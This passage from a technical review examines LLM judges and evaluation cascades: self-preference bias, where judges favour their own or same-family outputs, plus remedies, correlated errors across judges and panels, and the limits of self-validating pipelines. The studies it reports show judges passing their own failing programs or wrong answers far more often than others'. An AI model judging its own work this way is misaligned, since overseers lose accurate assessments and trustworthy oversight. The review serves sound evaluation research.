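Poor judging also raises a model's DBG score. The score was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, and 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, so the team recommended larger judges. But a judge that guesses at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers deserved to win 8% of the pairs, its DBG score would be 42 without any self-preference.

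### A judge's own errors and other models' errors

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies, with 16 models in all. To remove the effect of the judge's incompetence, they found cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and replaced the judge's answer with another model's that was also worse than the rival's. They then measured how much less likely the judge was to vote for the replacement.

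The smallest Qwen2.5 model gave its own losing chat answers an average probability of 49.8%, and other models' losing answers almost exactly the same. It was guessing, which probably explains its high DBG score. Across the experiments, errors of this kind accounted for an average 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. That average includes experiments where the judge rated other models' losing answers higher than its own, which count as more than 100%. Capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

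The remaining bias was larger in the stronger models. The next table shows Qwen2.5 judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, in pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong.

| Judge's size (parameters) | Average vote for its own wrong answer | Excess over other models' wrong answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 53.9% | 2.8 points | 173 |
| 7 billion | 52.8% | 10.3 points | 111 |
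| 14 billion | 60.0% | 12.9 points | 70 |
| 32 billion | 67.6% | 17.1 points | 66 |
| 72 billion | 62.0% | 19.3 points | 50 |

This reverses the pattern in the DBG scores. Larger judges make fewer errors, but a larger share of the errors they make on their own answers seems to depend on authorship. Strong judges get few questions wrong, so their figures come from small samples.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found that models strongly favoured their own wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each of six open models judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would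 therefore accept about 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

The judges may have been repeating a mistake rather than favouring their own work. When a model answered the question again without seeing its first answer, it repeated the error, or gave a compatible answer, in 79% of cases. A judge that misreads an image the same way twice will accept its own wrong answer and reject a different wrong answer. To rule this out, a study has to compare the judge's answer with another model's answer that contains the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues ran that check on their own data, with similar but noisier results. The main comparison by Jin and colleagues used all the other models' wrong answers, so it cannot separate a repeated mistake from favouritism.

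### Judges that underrate their own work

Some judges are biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models for bias in either direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every model's answers to 100 requests, and the team paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model then judged pairs that included its own answer, in both orders. The team measured how often the model picked its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same model picked a designated answer both times when judging pairs of other models' answers.

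Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was +30.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine underrated themselves and three had a bias close to zero. Seven of the 20 were poor at choosing between answers of clearly different quality, so their results mean little. Among the other 13, six favoured themselves and five underrated themselves.

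The baseline corrects only for position effects, although Yang and colleagues present it as a correction for stylistic preferences. It counts each pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer designated once, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent across the two orders, whatever kind of answer the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and writes the longest ones would still appear to favour itself, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may simply prefer a style that it doesn't write in.

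*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread with another method. It compared the rating that each judge gave its own answers with the average rating from the other judges. On one benchmark, the differences ranged from −38% for GPT-4o to +90% for the small model GLM-4-Flash. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction to every judge's ratings of its own answers.

### Labels that name the author

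Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The elements were fixed sentences, so the models could choose the content but not the wording. The same ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

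When the selections were anonymous, seven of the ten judges rated their own higher on average. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. After the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same rating, the remaining difference was 0.003 points.

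The team then labelled each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Selections with the "own" label averaged 4.9 and those with the "other" label 4.5, and the gap was nearly the same whether the label was true or false. All ten judges gave higher ratings to selections with the "own" label. Compared with the unlabelled ratings, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them.

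The task shows that a prompt can create self-preference, but it cannot show whether judges favour their own prose, because it involved no writing. A developer who asks a model to "check your previous answer" is telling the model that it wrote the answer, and can avoid the effect by presenting the answer without an author.

### Self-preference under a rubric

A judge has less room for taste when it only has to decide whether an answer meets a specific criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this removes self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was whether a program would pass a particular test, and running the program supplied the reference label. The team looked only at failed criteria and computed

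ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A second ratio covers other models from the judge's family. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has more subjective criteria, and the reference there was a majority vote of five judges.

| Judge | Accuracy, LiveCodeBench | Ratio for its own programs | Ratio for relatives' programs | Ratio for its own answers, HealthBench |
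|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 11.9 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91% | 6.0 | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.10 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench and had by far the highest ratio. An accurate judge can have a high ratio because it passes very few of other models' failures. If it passed 1% of those, a ratio of 20 would mean it passed 20% of its own. A judge with high overall accuracy can therefore still be seriously biased towards one model.

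Pombal and colleagues considered whether GPT-5's failures are just harder to spot. They grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges in the study judged them correctly. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the easiest group. However, this does not rule out a repeated mistake. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread it the same way when judging that program. Grouping by difficulty doesn't test for this, because it doesn't compare GPT-5's program with another that contains the same misreading.

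On HealthBench, the bias was large enough to change a ranking. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored its own outputs 4.6 points out of 100 above the reference score, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points above. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe a fault, such as being too wordy, than on criteria that describe a merit.

### Remedies

The table lists four remedies with published measurements. The measures differ, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

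| Remedy | Measure of bias | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite both answers in one style | DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B (base version) | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Judge five qualities separately | average bias of four models | 21.7 points | about 15 points |
| Take a majority vote of five judges | GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Adjust ratings towards the judges' consensus | range of self-ratings around other judges' average | −21% to +56% | −15% to +4% |

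Rewriting had a large effect in the tests by Chen and colleagues, which suggests that much of that judge's bias came from favouring familiar style. Rewriting requires another model call for each answer, and the rewriting model can introduce errors. The bias also has causes other than style. When Pombal and colleagues compared programs whose text was about equally predictable to the judge, they still found a ratio of 1.48 among the most predictable ones.

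For the second remedy, Yang and colleagues had the judge pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority of the five choices. They report that this reduced bias by 31.5% on average, but they tested only four models, all chosen for their high bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the reduction for the other three must have averaged less than 20%. LongCat-Flash-Chat still had a bias of about 9 points, above the team's 8-point threshold for substantial bias.

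A panel dilutes each judge's bias but requires more verdicts, which works against the purpose of a cheap pipeline. The panel also helped less on instruction-following criteria, where none of the five judges showed a statistically clear improvement.

The consensus method of Zhang and colleagues uses a small neural network to adjust ratings without any human labels. Its narrower range comes partly from its training, which pulls every judge towards the average. Better evidence comes from a separate comparison with human rankings, in which the average correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.81. If most judges share a bias, the consensus has it too, and the adjustment may reinforce it.

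Having a model reason before it gives a verdict does not reliably reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the results were inconsistent and Qwen models often became more biased. On instruction-following criteria, reasoning settings raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to about 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The margins of error are wide, but reasoning seems to have removed more of its errors in judging other models' outputs than in judging its own.

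### The bias in a routed pipeline

In a cascade, the effect of self-preference depends on which verdicts the pipeline keeps. Suppose a developer compares a model with a rival on 100 pairs, and the cascade keeps 70 first-stage verdicts and escalates 30. The model's win rate is then too high by

*k* × *b*₁ + (1 − *k*) × *b*₂

where *k* is the share of verdicts kept, *b*₁ is the first stage's bias on the kept pairs and *b*₂ is the fallback's bias on the escalated ones.

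If the model under test is also the first-stage evaluator, it judges every pair. Suppose it awards itself 5 undeserved wins in 100 pairs. An unbiased fallback removes this bias if all 5 verdicts fall below the confidence threshold, because it judges those pairs again. If all 5 are above the threshold, the pairs never reach the fallback, and the model's win rate stays 5 points too high however good the fallback is.

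If the model is the fallback instead, its bias can affect only the 30 escalated pairs. A 10-point bias on those pairs would raise its overall win rate by 3 points. But escalated pairs tend to be difficult, and a model may be especially poor at finding its own errors on such items. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking in advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. It was also more likely to accept its own correct steps (93%) than GPT-5's (85%).

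A model can also favour the outputs of other models in its family. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed failing programs by GPT-OSS 120B 12 times as often as those by unrelated models, and GPT-OSS 120B passed GPT-5's failing programs 9 times as often. A cascade from one to the other would therefore send uncertain verdicts about either model's programs to a judge with a similar bias. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found that models in the same family also favoured each other's image captions, and suggest that shared components and training data are the cause.

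Some pipelines have a model check its own answer to decide whether to call a larger one. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) found only marginal gains from self-checks by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Checks by the 8-billion-parameter version were generally better value. The comparison doesn't isolate self-preference, because the larger model is also a better judge.

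A confidence threshold catches self-preference only if the judge's confidence is low when it favours its own outputs. No published experiment appears to have tested whether this happens in a cascade of judges. Li and colleagues' JudgeBench results cannot show whether it does, because both answers in each pair come from the same model.

The closest evidence comes from Roytburg and colleagues, who measured judges' uncertainty by computing the entropy of each vote, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the judge votes for a given answer. An even split has an entropy of 1, and a probability of 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47. Judges that were uncertain about their own losing answers were about as uncertain about other models' losing answers, with a correlation of 0.85. A threshold on uncertainty would therefore probably escalate both at similar rates. It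 would catch some biased verdicts, but only because it catches errors in general. These results are averages, so some verdicts could still be both biased and confident.

A direct test would give the first-stage judge its own wrong answers and other models' answers with the same mistakes, then compare how many of its verdicts on each set reach the threshold. A developer can run a simpler version by including the judge's own answers in the labelled set and checking them separately. A threshold tuned only on other models' answers could look safe but still let through biased verdicts on the judge's own.

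A router can avoid the problem more directly by sending each answer to a judge from another model family. The pipeline usually knows which model wrote the answer, so the router can do this without first estimating confidence. This removes self-preference in the strict sense, but a judge from another family can still miss many errors. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini accepted 55% of the wrong answers that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to school mathematics problems.

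## Shared errors: when a second evaluator repeats the first one's mistakes

When a fallback is wrong on the same items as the first-stage judge, escalation costs money and returns the same wrong verdict.

### Error correlation

Error correlation is the degree to which two evaluators are wrong on the same items. To measure it, an analyst writes a 1 for every item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, then computes the ordinary correlation *r* between the two judges' lists. If the judges have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of items that both get wrong is

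both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to split shared error into two parts. The first term is the overlap that independent judges would have by chance, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds.

The table shows two invented judges, each right on 80 of 100 items with two possible labels.

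| Error correlation | Both wrong | Same verdict | Wrong when they agree | Errors of the first judge that the second gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 68 | 6% | 16 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 84 | 14% | 8 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 20% | 0 of 20 |

The two judges' errors are independent in the top row and fully shared in the bottom row, where the second judge adds no information. If the first judge's confidence scores perfectly identified its 20 errors, a cascade would escalate only those items. It would then be right on 96, 88 or 80 items, depending on the row, although the second judge's own accuracy is 80% in all three. The more errors the judges share, the more often they agree, but the less their agreement indicates that a verdict is right. When they share every error, an agreed verdict is no more likely to be right than one judge's verdict alone.

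A cascade always returns a verdict from one of its judges, so it cannot be right on an item that all of them get wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) applies the same limit to routers and votes, and proves that with three or more models, the error correlations between pairs don't determine the limit. Suppose three judges each get two of four items wrong. If their errors fall on items 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, every pair has an error correlation of zero, but all three miss item 1. If the third judge instead misses items 2 and 3, the correlations are still zero, but no item is missed by all three.

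Joint failures are more common than one would expect from pairwise correlations. Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems to solve, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%.

### Language models that repeat a cheap judge's confident errors

A decision-only judge such as JEV writes no reasoning, so it might make different mistakes from a judge that reasons first. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with JEV and Perplexity's Decider, an open-weight model of the same kind. They compared both with three lower-priced language models that reason before answering: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every judge received the same 5,003 items, each pairing a text with one criterion from a rubric. The items came from seven public benchmarks with human labels, which the team arranged into nine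 panels. Two panels had yes-or-no criteria, and the other seven mostly had criteria rated on a scale, such as an essay's grammar from 1 to 5.

JEV looked like a promising first stage. It was significantly more accurate than the language models in four of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in four, and the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much.

The team then took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven panels with scales. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these 84 items, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer. Some repetition is expected, because judges that all rate strictly will often choose the same level. To set a baseline, the team counted how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and label. At those rates, independent errors would have produced 50.3% repeats. For the Decider's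 most confident errors, the share of repeats was 86.5%, against a baseline of 47.9%.

More expensive models from the same three providers repeated 94.8% of JEV's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. Two of the three more expensive models were older than their cheaper counterparts, so the comparison is a weak test of whether a stronger judge would help.

JEV's confidence was somewhat informative, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of the seven panels with scales. But the language models repeated JEV's errors most often where its confidence was highest, and a cascade keeps those high-confidence verdicts. Where both judges make the same error, a cascade can do no better than its fallback. In the best JEV cascade on each of those seven panels, JEV was right and the fallback wrong on at most 14 of the kept items.

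The next table compares the best single judge on each panel to cascades that start with JEV. The "best threshold" column uses a threshold chosen on the test items, which no developer could do in advance. The "tested threshold" column uses a threshold chosen on half of the texts and scored on the other half. The last column gives the cost of a cascade that matches the best language model, as a share of that model's cost.

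| Panel | Best single judge | Gain, best threshold | Gain, tested threshold | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 81.0% | −0.4 | −1.0 | 7% |
| Medical chatbot replies | 79.6% | +2.0 | +1.5 | 16% |
| Learners' essays | 29.8% | 0.0 | −0.1 | 100% |
| Single dialogue turns | 70.7% | −5.2 | −7.3 | 46% |
| Whole dialogues | 59.7% | 0.0 | −0.9 | 78% |
| Assistant replies | 54.3% | +0.6 | −0.9 | 36% |
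| Long answers to questions | 71.5% | +0.6 | +0.6 | 39% |
| Replies about a topic | 70.6% | +0.3 | −0.7 | 48% |
| Replies in character | 74.6% | +1.3 | +0.8 | 31% |

The cascades saved more than half the cost on seven panels but added almost no accuracy. They fell short on single dialogue turns because the best judge there was JEV itself with the question in another form. Giving the language models whole rubrics or having them reason for longer raised the largest gain to only 2.7 points, even with the best possible threshold. With the more expensive models as fallbacks, no cascade beat the best single judge from either price tier by more than 1.7 points.

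With the cheaper fallbacks, cascades that started with the Decider gained at most 1.7 points over the best single judge. On the learners' essays, one cascade beat its fallback, Gemini, by 17.4 points because the Decider was right on many items that Gemini got wrong. But Gemini was right on only 9.4% of the items the Decider got wrong, compared with 52.8% of the items the Decider got right. Escalating to Gemini could therefore correct few of the Decider's errors, and the Decider alone, given the question in another form, was more accurate than the cascade.

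### Shared mistakes or missing conventions

In this study, a verdict counts as an error when it differs from the human label, so the judges may agree with one another because they read the rubric the same way and the raters read it differently. On six of the seven panels with scales, JEV and all three language models gave lower average ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria.

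The essays show how this could happen. Trained raters scored the work of English learners in grades 8 to 12, and their training would have taught them what to expect from such learners. The judges had only the written levels, which separate "many" grammar errors from "some", and a note that level 5 meant native-like facility. JEV matched the grammar label on 0.4% of essays, while the two raters matched each other on 50.4%. Adding one level to every rating on all the essay criteria raised the accuracy of JEV and the language models to between 47% and 60%. A constant shift like this explains much of the shortfall on the essays, but the baseline of 50.3% already allows for uniformly strict judges.

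Other disagreements suggest that the labels are wrong. Two of three raters gave the top mark for factual accuracy to an answer claiming that an SD card needs no power supply. JEV and all three language models rated it only partially accurate. Selecting a judge's most confident errors tends to pick out such cases, because when an easy item has a wrong label, a confident correct answer is counted as an error, and every competent judge will give that same answer. On the panels with several raters, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed.

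Random noise in the labels cannot explain all the errors, because it would push them in both directions, and 99.5% of JEV's errors on the essays were too low. Missing conventions don't explain all of them either. The Decider read the same criteria and, in one form of the question, matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, about as often as the two raters matched each other. The Decider's published list of training data doesn't explain why.

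The two explanations have different remedies. If all the judges make the same mistake, a developer needs a different kind of evaluator. If they are missing a convention, adding it to the rubric or showing a few rated examples might correct every judge, and a more expensive fallback without that information would add little. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test adding examples.

### The effective number of votes

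Panels of judges face the same problem as cascades, and their agreement can look even more convincing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. On the MNLI and SNLI data sets, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each data set supplied 1,000 items with 100 human labels apiece, and the majority label was the reference.

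Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance of their error by *k*. When the votes are correlated, the variance falls by less, and the number of independent votes that would give the same reduction is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On MNLI it was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 votes. Five such judges would be worth 1.95. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so no number of judges with this correlation could exceed about 2.6. The formula measures how much averaging steadies the verdict. It doesn't show whether the verdict is right.

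Kohli found the loss in accuracy by simulating nine judges that voted independently but kept the real judges' habits, such as confusing one label with another. To account for harder items, Kohli estimated these habits separately at three levels of human disagreement. The table also includes a fourth test, on answer pairs from RewardBench.

| Data set | Effective votes | Simulated independent vote | Actual majority vote | Best single judge | Best reweighted vote |
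|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 92.7% |

The judges' vote scored 7 to 22 points lower than it would have if their errors were independent. Even when all nine judges chose the same label, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. With independent errors, that rate would be about 0.02%.

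The last column gives the result for the better of two established ways to combine votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without labels, so it treats judges that err together as reliable. The other method weights each judge by its accuracy on labelled items. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap. A third method, which chose weights to cancel correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. On MNLI, having the judges reason first raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

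Some of the correlation comes from ambiguous items. When people disagree about an item, an automated judge or a human annotator that sides with a large minority is counted as wrong. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would be worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on these data sets, which is still about twice the judges' figure. Ambiguity also cannot explain the judges' low figure on RewardBench, whose labels don't depend on a divided crowd.

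Adding many more judges on the same three tasks made no difference. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes by this formula. The count rose to between 2.3 and 3.8 when the aim was to reproduce the split among the 100 human labels. In a small panel, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker models whose errors overlapped less raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. However, finding such replacements requires reference labels.

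### When a panel of judges helps

These results seem to conflict with *Replacing Judges with Juries*, which recommends panels. Verga and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. For three sets of factual questions, the judges checked answers against a reference. The scores below for those sets are Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with people and 1 for perfect agreement. The last row gives the correlation between each judge's ranking of chat models and a ranking from human votes.

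| Task | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Ranking of chat models | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every task and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. But the best of its three members also beat GPT-4 on every task, and on the factual questions the panel was hardly better than that member. Kohli compared the panel with its best member, so the two studies' findings are consistent where they overlap. GPT-4 also performed unusually poorly here. Verga and colleagues found that telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, about the level of GPT-3.5.

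The panel ranked models better than any of its members did. A ranking depends on average scores, and judges that each favour different models partly cancel one another's biases. On one set of multi-step questions, the panel's errors in scoring different models had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. A panel can also protect a developer who has no labels and so cannot tell which judge is best. A developer who has labels often does better to use the best judge alone. When 15 models answered multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

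### Whether stronger models make more similar errors

If errors become more alike as models improve, better judges will be less useful as checks on one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

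Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Models less accurate than this judge scored too high, because it marked their wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistakes. More accurate models scored too low, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

High accuracy makes two models agree more often by chance, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for. In its simplest form, with two possible labels, their measure is

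(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent judges that are each right on 80% of items would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they agree on 84%, the score is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, the same as the error correlation in the first table. The full measure also uses the probabilities models give each option, and it counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

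Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so the team doubts that difficulty explains the trend. Errors in the answer keys could still contribute, because when a key is wrong, strong models that all answer correctly appear to share a mistake.

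Both studies examined how models from 2025 or earlier answer questions, so they don't show that the newest judges share more errors than older ones. How often evaluators share errors also depends on the task. In the JEV cascade, GPT-6 Astra repeated only a fifth of JEV's errors on JudgeBench, where reasoning can reveal the right answer.

Choosing a fallback evaluator from another model family helps less than the lower error correlation suggests. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), came from different families. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 15 open models to judge whether claims were true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation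 also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

A developer can compare fallback evaluators on the labelled items that the first stage would escalate. Suppose a cascade escalates 30 of 100 items. One fallback is right on 85 of the 100 but on only 18 of the escalated items, and another is right on 82 of the 100 and on 22 of the escalated items. The cascade is four percentage points more accurate with the second fallback, even though that fallback is less accurate across all 100 items.

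## Self-validation: whether a pipeline can confirm its own scores

Comparing fallbacks in this way takes reference labels. A developer without any might hope to confirm a pipeline's scores from the inside, because the judges agree with one another, their confidence is high, or the expensive judge upholds the cheap one's verdicts. The argument that no such check can work has three premises:

1. A closed pipeline has only its own record to go on, which consists of outputs, verdicts, confidences and agreements.
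2. Different sets of true labels fit the same record, and they give the evaluators different accuracies.
3. A check confirms the scores only if it would have come out differently had the scores been wrong.

A closed pipeline can check its scores only by calculating something from its own records. If those records could be the same whether the scores are right or wrong, the check could give the same result either way, so it cannot confirm the scores.

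### One record, many accuracies

Suppose two judges mark 100 answers as pass or fail and agree on 90 of them. The table shows four of the many possibilities that fit their verdicts.

| Shared verdicts that are right (of 90) | Disputed items that judge 1 gets right (of 10) | Accuracy of judge 1 | Accuracy of judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 90 | 5 | 95% | 95% |
| 60 | 5 | 65% | 65% |
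| 0 | 0 | 0% | 10% |

The judges' stated confidence doesn't settle which row is true. If both judges always state 95% confidence, they are perfectly calibrated in the second row and overconfident by 30 points in the third. A developer may reasonably think the first two rows are more likely, but usually because similar judges did well on labelled benchmarks, and the record doesn't include those results.

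More judges do not solve the problem. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove this for panels of any size that sort items into two classes, such as toxic and harmless, when the judges' errors may depend on one another in any way. Let *θ* be the true share of toxic items. The share of items that receive a particular pattern of verdicts *u* is then

*p*(*u*) = (1 − *θ*) × *q*₀(*u*) + *θ* × *q*₁(*u*)

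where *q*₀(*u*) is how often the pattern occurs among harmless items and *q*₁(*u*) how often it occurs among toxic ones. The developer sees only *p*. If the verdicts have nothing to do with toxicity, *q*₀ and *q*₁ both equal *p*, and the equation holds for every *θ* from 0 to 1. Assuming that toxic items get at least as many "toxic" votes as harmless ones doesn't help, because equal numbers satisfy that assumption too. The proof has a blunt consequence for error bars. Any method that gives a range for *θ*, and promises to be right 95% of the time whatever the judges are like, must return the whole range from 0 to 1 at least 90% of the time.

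Outside information narrows the range quickly. Suppose a judge marks 60% of items as toxic, and we know from a labelled set that it correctly identifies at least 90% of toxic items and at least 80% of harmless ones. The bounds that Chen, Rambachan and Tamer derive then put *θ*, the true share of toxic items, between (0.6 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.8 = 50% and 0.6 / 0.9 = 67%.

Common internal checks do not satisfy the third premise. One such check is to measure how evenly a panel's votes split and trust the items with the least disagreement. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that this measure is zero for every unanimous panel, whether the panel is right or wrong.

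A pipeline can also check a sample of the cheap judge's verdicts against the expensive judge, but this measures only how often the two agree. With two possible labels, that agreement limits only the gap between the judges' error rates, which cannot exceed the share of items on which they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of items, the cheap judge's accuracy is between 90% and 100% if the expensive judge is right 95% of the time, but between 55% and 65% if the expensive judge is right 60% of the time. A third judge could check the expensive one, but its own accuracy would also need checking.

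### Inferring accuracy from three judges

The second premise has a well-known exception, the Dawid–Skene method, which Kohli applied to panels of judges. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the method for people who fill in patient records when the patient's true answers are unknown. It alternates between estimating the true answers from the error rates and estimating the error rates from the answers. It assumes that the observers' errors are independent.

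A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose three judges with accuracies *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ choose between two labels, are equally accurate on both, and make independent errors. Judges 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

which rearranges to 2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1). The other two pairs give equations of the same form. Multiplying two of them and dividing by the third leaves one unknown:

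(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1)

If the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Judge 1 is therefore right either 90% or 10% of the time. The other judges' accuracies are 80% and 70% in the first case, and 20% and 30% in the second. The assumption that the judges do better than chance rules out the second case.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) solved the general case, in which a judge may be more accurate on one label than the other. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and the patterns' shares add up to 1, so only seven of the shares are independent. The seven unknowns are how common the first label is and each judge's accuracy on each label. If the judges' errors are independent, there are exactly two solutions, one of which is true.

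The method can work well when independence holds. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024) applied it to small neural networks that predicted from census records whether a person had a job. The figures below come from the published verdict counts for three networks on 20,000 records. For comparison, the last column shows the results of treating the majority vote as the truth.

| | Actual | Inferred from agreement | Majority vote as truth |
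|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of network 1 | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
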